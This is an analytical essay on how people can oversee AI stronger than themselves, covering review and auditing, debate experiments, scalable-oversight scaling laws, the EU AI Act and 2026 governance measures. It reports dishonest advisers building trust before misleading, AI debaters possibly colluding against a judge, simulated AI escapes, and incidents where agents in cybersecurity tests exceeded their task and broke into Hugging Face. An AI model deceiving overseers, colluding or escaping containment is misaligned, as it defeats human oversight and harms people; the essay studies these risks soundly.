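All three kinds of checking get harder as the machine improves. Testers and auditors need more cases, which money and computing power can supply. The reviewer needs better judgment, which doesn't come from working longer hours. When the machine is 99.9% accurate, wrongly changing one right answer in 2,500 cancels out the benefit of the review. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people tend to worsen the performance of an AI stronger than they are fits this prediction.

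Approval can stay worthwhile for longer when the stakes are high. If missing an error is 100 times as bad as spoiling a right answer, the reviewer of the 99.9% machine can spoil up to 4% of right answers before review does more harm than good. Reviewers can also send doubtful cases for a second look instead of changing them, so that a false alarm causes a delay rather than a wrong answer. Approval should therefore last longest for rare, serious decisions and disappear first from high-volume routine work.

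Testers mostly avoid the override problem because they don't change answers. If they wrongly suspect a flaw, they lose some time. They can also search for flaws deliberately. Suppose a flaw affects one output in 10,000. A reviewer who handles 200 outputs a day sees it about once every 50 working days and, with a 40% catch rate, notices it about once every 125. A tester who suspects the flaw can try to trigger it the same afternoon.

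Finding flaws in AI systems takes longer as the systems improve. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute look for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways around a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, says the time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

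Auditing remains most useful where later events show which answer was right. An auditor doesn't need to read mammograms better than the AI if they can wait two years to see which women develop cancer. An audit can also show whether reviewers meet the override condition, provided the hospital records the machine's and the reviewer's answers separately. But an audit comes too late to fix an irreversible mistake. And for a prison sentence or a translated novel, there may be no later event that shows which answer is right, so the auditor can only compare the machine's answer with their own judgment.

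### Advisers who may be lying

The machines in the earlier cases err by accident. KataGo, for example, doesn't choose the mistakes that a reviewer is most likely to miss. An AI with its own aims might choose such mistakes, and people could then catch a smaller share of its errors as it became more capable. Researchers have therefore tested whether a weaker party can get useful help from stronger advisers when some of those advisers are working against it.

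In 2023, volunteers played two games of what they called deception chess. A weak player faced a chess program and took advice from three stronger players. One adviser was trying to help, and the other two were secretly trying to make the player lose. Each game was limited to about three hours.

The organiser estimated that the player in the first game was roughly 400 rating points weaker than the program and would have scored about 9% against it without advice. The advisers were about 700 points stronger than the player. The player won, but ended the game 70% confident that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. The dishonest advisers had given mostly good advice early on to earn trust, and one of them even talked the player out of a poor move that the honest adviser had recommended.

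The second player, who was new to chess and had stronger advisers, lost. The honest adviser insisted that one capture would be a terrible blunder, but the player was short of time and made the capture anyway. The advisers had found it hard to discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles, which a dishonest adviser can do as easily as an honest one.

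These games fit the idea that oversight gets harder as the skill gap widens, but they can't establish it, because there were only two and they differed in other ways. The organiser had hoped to run many more but never did. The second player had trouble with chess notation, which some people who discussed the game thought spoiled the test. It seems a fair part of the test, though, since a layperson supervising an expert AI would be confused in similar ways.

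### Letting advisers argue

Debate is a more formal version of the same idea. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge, human or AI, picks one. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 507 people, using ten little-known developments in science and technology. In the basic version, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. In another version, a single AI adviser argued for either the true statement or the false one.

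Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with the single adviser. The rise is statistically significant, but the percentages imply that the basic debate group had only 92 people. With so few people, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, or than the single-adviser group's 48.8%. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve.

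Pooling people's answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined judgments in small groups and gave more weight to the confident people's answers, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), used claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

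The single-adviser results are more relevant to everyday checking, because an employee who approves one AI's recommendations hears nobody argue the other side. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed with a single adviser more often as the adviser became stronger, and became less accurate as a result. This is worrying, but the advisers in such experiments argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real AI product is usually right much more than half the time, so deferring to it does less harm.

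AI companies would like AI judges to do this work, because human judgment is slow and expensive. In Carro's experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers also had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts. Outvoted copies gave in 25.8% of the time when they were right and 17.7% of the time when they were wrong. In panels of seven drawn from different models, outvoted judges gave in more often when they were wrong.

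In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. An AI judge can therefore be more accurate than a person even if debate does little to improve it.

### As the skill gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's chances of success change with the gap in ability between it and its opponent. They had stronger and weaker AI models compete in four games, with no human players, and used Elo scores from a public leaderboard as the measure of each model's general ability. Depending on the game, the overseer had to identify a hidden opponent in a group discussion, judge a debate, spot a deliberate fault in a program, or stop a simulated AI from escaping a company's control.

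They estimate the following success rates for an overseer 400 points weaker than the system it oversees.

| Game | Overseer's success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Group discussion | 13.5% |
| Faulty program | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

The 51.7% success rate for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, so debate is hardly an exception. A more encouraging result is that more capable models were better judges of debates on one set of questions, while more capable debaters were no better at winning.

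These estimates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks an even stronger one. The chain fails if any step fails. If the overseer is 400 Elo points weaker than the strongest model and the task favours neither side, the Elo formula gives the overseer a 9% chance of success in one step. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points raises the chance at each step to 24%, but the chance that both succeed is only 0.24², or 6%.

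If a task favours the overseer by 400 points, the overseer would beat an equally capable opponent 91% of the time. One step of oversight then succeeds 50% of the time, and two nested steps succeed 0.76², or 58%, of the time. In this simple model, nesting helps only on tasks that favour the overseer.

The experiments have serious limits as a guide to real oversight. The researchers told the models to play these parts, and playing at an escape is very different from carrying one out. Many of the planted faults would have been obvious to a human programmer. Since no people took part, the percentages don't show how well a person could check a much stronger AI.

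### Rules that require a human overseer

Many governments require a person to oversee their algorithms. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He cites evidence that people can't do the oversight the policies demand, and argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use. He proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its human overseers could do their job. The public would then review the agency's case before it adopted the algorithm.

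In the radiology experiments, even specialists combined the AI's estimates badly with their own, which supports Green's first point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people read pretrial case files, some with an algorithm's risk score. Participants anchored on the score, and in some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

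Workload makes this worse. Green said that people who oversee systems such as Gmail's spam protection have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Someone who has to approve 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that approving every case becomes rubber-stamping when volumes are high.

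Some evidence points the other way. Green himself cites a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which staff who screened calls about child welfare were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. The screeners seem to have had information that the algorithm lacked, as radiologists do when they know a patient's history.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) replies on more theoretical grounds that a rule can require effective oversight rather than just a person's presence. Someone who monitors a system and can step in may protect people better than someone who approves every case with little scrutiny. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly recommends that people approve the system as a whole, monitor it in use, and decide individual cases only when a lot of money is at stake or the person affected is vulnerable.

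These replies concede most of Green's argument about approving each output, and give the person work where the override condition matters less. The main disagreement is over whether a law can make oversight effective by requiring it to be. Green would want an agency to prove first that the oversight works, which seems wise given how often trained professionals have failed such tests.

### What Article 14 asks for

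The best-known rule of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems, including many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the market would count as high-risk.

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between a system's provider and its deployer, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, which uses it, must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. Overseers should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.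 Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

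People can do some of what Article 14 requires, such as stopping a system, if they have a stop button and the authority to press it. Noticing a wrong output is much harder, and awareness of automation bias may not help. The radiologists in Agarwal's study gave the AI too little weight on average, so a warning about trusting machines too much could have made their readings worse.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty to make overseers aware of the bias falls on the provider, although working conditions, which the deployer controls, help cause it too. They add that the duty would be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a machine usually requires knowing the right answer, which nobody knows in many of these decisions. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

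However, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* interprets an overseer as someone who can intervene without taking part in each decision. A deployer could therefore rely on testing, monitoring and audits for most cases. Deployers of stand-alone systems could use the 16-month postponement to find out which arrangement catches the most errors.

### Inside AI laboratories

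AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. People there still set research directions, review work and authorise expensive or dangerous steps, such as training a new model, releasing it or giving agents access to the internet. The companies reveal little about how much time staff spend on each task, so the best clues come from individual projects. In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, for example, mathematicians directed the agents.

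Reviewing is the part of the work most exposed to the growing volume of code. If agents write ten times as much code and the review team stays the same size, reviewers must either give each change a tenth of the attention or stop reading most changes. A sensible company would have people read the changes that affect security or training and leave AI to check the rest. This would be like a breast screening programme that sends only suspicious mammograms to two doctors.

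An episode at AISI illustrates the authorising role, although AISI is a testing institute, not a developer. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then paused the riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design. They resumed most of the work about two months after the report. Staff didn't have to be better at hacking than the agents to make these decisions, but they did need to find out what the agents had done.

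The information people need to check AI systems may become harder to get. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that rapid AI progress has outpaced several oversight practices, and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a system.

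Setting directions for AI systems may last longer as a human role than reviewing their work. In Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar of King's College London argue that the last human job will be telling AI what people want. People have unusually good evidence about their own wishes, but customers already give companies a lot of this information for free, so few people may be paid to provide it. Knowing what you want from a complicated system also isn't enough to let you check whether you got it.

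### Where a weaker checker can succeed

Some answers, such as formal proofs and the prime factors of a very long number, are much easier to check than to find. Splitting such a number into its two prime factors can take months of computing, while checking them takes one multiplication. In these cases it hardly matters how far the machine surpasses the people checking it, because the check is almost never wrong. People still have to make sure that the machine answered the right question, though, and there is no comparably quick and reliable check for an economic policy or a safety plan.

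AI can also help the checker. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second AI, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether the answer was right. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale in three of five combinations of models, and made no difference in the other two.

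The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. In those combinations, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. Under the override condition, a reviewer of a very accurate machine needs this kind of help, which catches more errors without spoiling more right answers.

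A single critique was enough, and further rounds of argument added nothing. Elasky and colleagues stress that five combinations can't establish a general rule. They also used AI judges and problems with known answers. An employer could still run the same check on its own reviewers before relying on them, by measuring whether the tool spots errors better than they do and whether they follow up on its objections. But Engels and colleagues warn that advanced AIs meant to argue with each other might cooperate to deceive the judge.

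Human checkers also have some idea when they are right. Across Carro's basic debate and group discussion versions, people were correct 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, but 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100. An organisation could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else.

The prospects look best for people who search for flaws. KataGo's ring weakness showed that, with a program's help, people can find a way to beat a system far stronger than they are. The work is getting slower, but it was very quick to begin with. If a tester now needs five hours to find a way around a model's safety rules, another 40-fold increase would bring that to five weeks of full-time work, which any large AI company could easily afford.

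## What the cases predict for people who decide and answer for AI

The parties to a court case have to obey the judge's ruling because the judge holds the office, even if the judge isn't the best lawyer in the courtroom. If the ruling is bad, they can appeal. Authority, the right to make a decision that others must accept, is therefore separate from the skill to decide well. Machines have surpassed people in skill at many tasks, but that alone doesn't give a machine authority or take it from anyone.

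### Why a better machine might not take the post

Courts, legislatures, military commanders and company boards make decisions, such as prison sentences, taxes and orders to attack, that bind other people, many of whom never agreed to them. People can reasonably demand to know who was entitled to make such a decision and, if it was a bad one, to be able to appeal it or to sue, prosecute or vote out the person who made it. A machine has no career, money or liberty to lose, so these remedies don't work on it. On this argument, a person must hold the post, however good the machine is.

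Several of the cases support this. A statistical model can flag a suspected chess cheat, but officials still make the accusation and answer for it. After a computer had checked OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, the company still wanted a committee whose verdict physicists and mathematicians would accept. Sworn translators and American radiologists keep their roles partly because the law requires a person's signature.

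But even if someone must answer for a decision, a person doesn't have to make it. The maker of IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina without a doctor, agrees to compensate clinics for the program's errors. A company can do this for a million decisions that none of its staff looked at. If courts did the same, one chief judge might answer for a system that decided every small claim in the country, and the need for human authority would preserve only that judge's job.

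People can also keep their positions of authority but lose their influence over decisions. The Association for Human Mathematics complains that OpenAI ignored mathematicians' advice about which problems to attempt, but the company owned the computers and didn't need anyone's permission.

### Questions of fact and questions of judgment

Schneier (2025), a security technologist, proposes in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* that questions of fact should go to the most accurate machine and questions of judgment should stay with people. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, while the right immigration policy is a question of judgment because it depends on what a society values. He suggests that people could set the rules while machines apply them and send the hard cases back.

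The line works well for these two examples, but many decisions fall on both sides of it. Take the decision to recall a woman after a mammogram. Let *q* be the probability that she has cancer, *M* the harm of missing it and *F* the harm of recalling a healthy woman. Recalling her does less harm on average if *q* × *M* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *F*, which is the same as

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

*q* can be estimated from data, but comparing *M* with *F* requires a value judgment. In Germany's PRAIM study, doctors who overruled the AI's "normal" tags found one cancer for every 95 women they recalled. By this formula, those recalls were worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than about 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

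Somebody has to choose that ratio, but only once, because a machine can then apply it to every exam in the country. So even where Schneier's line holds, it protects the few people who write the rules but does little for the many who apply them. If nobody chooses the ratio openly, the engineer who sets the program's threshold chooses it by default.

One reader of Schneier's essay raised another difficulty in the comments, writing that self-driving cars might kill fewer people than human drivers do and that society might still understandably reject them. The facts about death rates don't settle whether to allow the cars.

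Another reader argued that once a society decides how to combine its members' values, there is probably a best policy, and a machine could find it more easily than people could. But deciding how to combine them is a large part of politics. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank three immigration policies:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open | Selective | Closed |
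| B | Selective | Closed | Open |
| C | Closed | Open | Selective |

Two-thirds of the voters prefer open to selective, two-thirds prefer selective to closed, and two-thirds prefer closed to open. Whichever of the three the government picks, a majority prefers another. A computer can apply any voting rule perfectly, but it can't show which rule the voters should use.

One reader raised a harder objection, recalling that people once thought machines could not play grandmaster chess. The reader asked what happens when somebody claims that a system is better at ethics or politics. If Schneier's line is about ability, it could fail as the belief about chess did. It is safer as a claim about who is entitled to decide. Voters are entitled to set their own immigration policy even if a machine would set a wiser one, much as two people may play chess without asking Stockfish for the moves.

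### Whether people accept a machine's ruling

Authority also depends on whether people will obey, and psychologists and lawyers have begun to test this for machine judges. In two experiments, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people rated legal proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. But the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave an interpretable decision, and in some versions the AI court seemed no less fair than a human one.

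The participants' reasons matter more for the future than the size of the gap. They mainly doubted that the AI would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly, and were less concerned about whether it understood the person in front of it. Doubts about accuracy should fade if the machines prove accurate, so this kind of resistance protects human judges only temporarily.

*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin et al., 2023) found more lasting reasons for resistance in two experiments with 1,822 people. Participants expected an algorithm to be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide the case. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complicated cases.

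All these people judged imaginary cases, so nobody lost a house or a child because of their answers. Tennis is a more realistic test, though the stakes are lower. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025, and professionals now play for millions of pounds under its calls. Where a ball landed is about as purely factual a question as officials face, so Schneier's line predicts this result.

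Wimbledon kept its chair umpires, who are in charge of the match. In one match, the electronic line-calling system failed to call a ball that had clearly landed out, because an operator had switched off part of the system by mistake. The umpire could have made the call but ordered the players to replay the point. One incident proves little, but it illustrates a risk that people who keep the final say over a machine that is nearly always right will get hardly any practice at intervening.

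### Taking the blame without having control

A person can also remain responsible after losing most of the control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure that they had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

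One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer stopped preventing dangerous manoeuvres. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to keep their lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down.

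The plane's warnings made this harder to work out. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action set off the alarm. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

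American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and started replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones. American aviation rules make the pilot in command the "final authority" over the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Under the certification standards, Elish explains, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so the pilot was the only part of the system that could officially fail.

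Elish objects to how people divided the blame. She doesn't deny that the pilots made a basic error or that automation has made flying much safer. She chose her accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common it is, and she gives a counterexample herself. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and people blamed the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had spent months establishing the cause.

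The blame for Flight 447 has since moved too. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal. According to Airways, the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" because they could have dealt sooner with the icing and inadequate pilot training. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that each received the maximum fine of €225,000. Together the fines come to less than €2,000 for each person who died. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026). A moral crumple zone needn't be permanent, but this one lasted for most of 17 years, and the pilots were not alive to defend themselves.

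### What the person would need

Someone who answers for a machine needs clear information about what it is doing, enough time to act on that information, and enough practice to use both. Elish thinks the pilots of Flight 447 had enough information and time to recover from the stall, but confusing alarms and the junior pilots' lack of practice at flying without automation made it hard to respond correctly. The person also needs the power to refuse or stop the machine. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers much of the information and the power to stop. Finally, the person needs protection from punishment for using that power, which is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with the technology.

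The recall formula shows why protection matters. Suppose a safety officer at an AI company must decide whether to delay a release. Let *q* now be the chance that the model would cause a disaster, *M* the loss from allowing one, and *F* the loss from a needless delay. If a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad for the public as a needless delay, the public would want the officer to delay any release with more than about a 0.1% chance of disaster.

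The officer's own losses are different. If a needless delay and a disaster would each end the officer's career, then *F* and *M* are equal, and a self-interested officer would stop the release only if disaster was more likely than not. Protecting the officer lowers *F*. If the officer loses a tenth as much from a needless delay as from a disaster, the threshold falls to about 9%. That is much better but still far above what the public would want, so below 9% the public has to rely on the officer's conscience.

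Making the officer suffer more for a disaster changes the other side of the formula and also lowers the threshold, which is a real argument for personal liability. But if the officer can't tell that the model is dangerous or has no power to stop the release, liability does no good and just creates a moral crumple zone.

### Who decides and who answers in 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

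In December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

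The internal team should have the best information, but its members depend on the company for their jobs. An outside auditor is more independent, though less than it seems if the company can replace an auditor it finds annoying. American financial auditing had this weakness until after the Enron scandal, when Congress gave independent directors the power to hire a listed company's auditor. AI companies could copy that arrangement without waiting for a law.

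Unless a company gives its safety team or auditor the power to block a release, they can only monitor, and the decision stays with its executives and board. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord has no penalties for missing the deadlines, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The most important thing to learn about the planned board is whether it will be able to stop anything.

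California has taken the more traditional route of suing OpenAI. In July 2026 hundreds of the company's agents, which were supposed to be isolated in a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's suit, filed on 16 November, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit is against the company rather than whichever employee was on duty, so it avoids the usual moral crumple zone.

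Nobody could have approved every action of hundreds of agents in real time, but people at OpenAI had time to decide beforehand how to isolate the agents and when to shut the test down. A court can examine those decisions without understanding the agents better than OpenAI does. Courts can be slow, though, as the Flight 447 case shows, and companies release new models every few months.

Rules for autonomous weapons are at a much earlier stage. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. For now, each country decides how much a person must do before a weapon fires.

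A rule that a commander must approve every attack would settle who answers for it, but the commander might still have no time to judge. Suppose one officer supervises 20 drones, and each proposes a target every ten minutes. The officer has 30 seconds for each proposal, mostly to look at information the drones have selected. Besides requiring approval, a useful rule would therefore have to limit how many weapons one person supervises or what those weapons may attack. The Pentagon aims to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo reported by DefenseScoop. That is more than a year before the end of the two years the experts have to draft rules.

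OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, is the only one of the four measures that concerns the machine's own conduct. A revision published on 29 October 2026 makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Under it, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

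Formally, OpenAI sets the boundaries and users decide what to do within them, but the model decides whatever its instructions don't cover, unless it stops to ask. This is close to the reverse of Schneier's proposal, in which machines handle the routine cases and return the hard ones to people. It may be unavoidable, because an agent that asked about every ambiguity would save its user little time. But a user who gives one sentence of instruction and receives a day's work may have to answer for all the decisions in it, despite having made very few of them.

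### Whether human authority will last

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI rebelling. People influence governments and companies visibly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly, because governments and companies need them. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines do this work, leaders have less reason to care what people want and less to fear from ignoring them. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily disregard them.

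Competition pushes companies and countries to reduce human control. A company that insists on close human oversight loses to a rival that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence fears falling behind one that uses faster machines. People may keep all their posts. Politicians still pass laws, but they ask an AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Oversight boards still meet, but can't follow what the systems are doing. The usual remedies can also make things worse. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes.

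Correspondence chess fits this forecast well. The rules have always given players the final say on every move, but players almost never overrule the engine, because a player who does is likely to lose to an opponent who follows it.

Tournament chess is the best counterexample. The same engines exist, but organisers ban them for everyone, so nobody falls behind by playing without one. Competition pushes humans out of a role when each competitor is free to drop them, but an authority that binds every competitor can prevent this. Health regulators can do this for hospitals. Countries in an arms race have no such authority over them, which is why the lack of agreement on binding rules in Geneva matters so much.

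The forecast also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, identifies uninterrupted progress as an assumption they share. Progress in 2026 makes that assumption more plausible than it was when Kulveit's team wrote, but better AI doesn't by itself show that institutions will hand over their decisions.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect institutions to slow the changes AI brings. They think AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, but that the pace of change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert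 reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced.

They regard existing institutions as an important source of stability but want serious reforms, and they criticise people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the case at greater length and compares AI with electricity and the internet.

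Radiology supports the argument of Kapoor and colleagues. Ten years after Hinton's forecast, payment rules, insurers and the need to test programs at each hospital still slow the use of AI. Translation shows the argument's limits, because agencies could switch to machines quickly where no institution required a person. In mathematics, OpenAI released hundreds of results before universities had worked out how to judge a young researcher's proofs. Kapoor and colleagues would expect this of work a computer can check, but it also shows that slow institutions give little protection when a company can bypass them.

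Institutional slowness protects human authority only if it delays the adoption of AI more than it delays the safeguards. The same caution that keeps a hospital from adopting a bad program also delays weapons rules and the EU's oversight duties.

The two forecasts are partly about different things. Kapoor and colleagues describe how fast society changes, while Kulveit and colleagues describe where it ends up, so both could be right if humans lose authority slowly enough. They disagree more sharply about whether reform can keep up. Kulveit's team says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, though it suggests measuring it, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes.

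Counting how often people overrule AI would be a poor measure on its own, since a low number could mean that people have given up or that the machine is usually right. Tracking what happens after someone objects would be more informative. The accord's auditors may provide an early example in 2027, if one of them advises against releasing a model that its client has spent billions of dollars to build.
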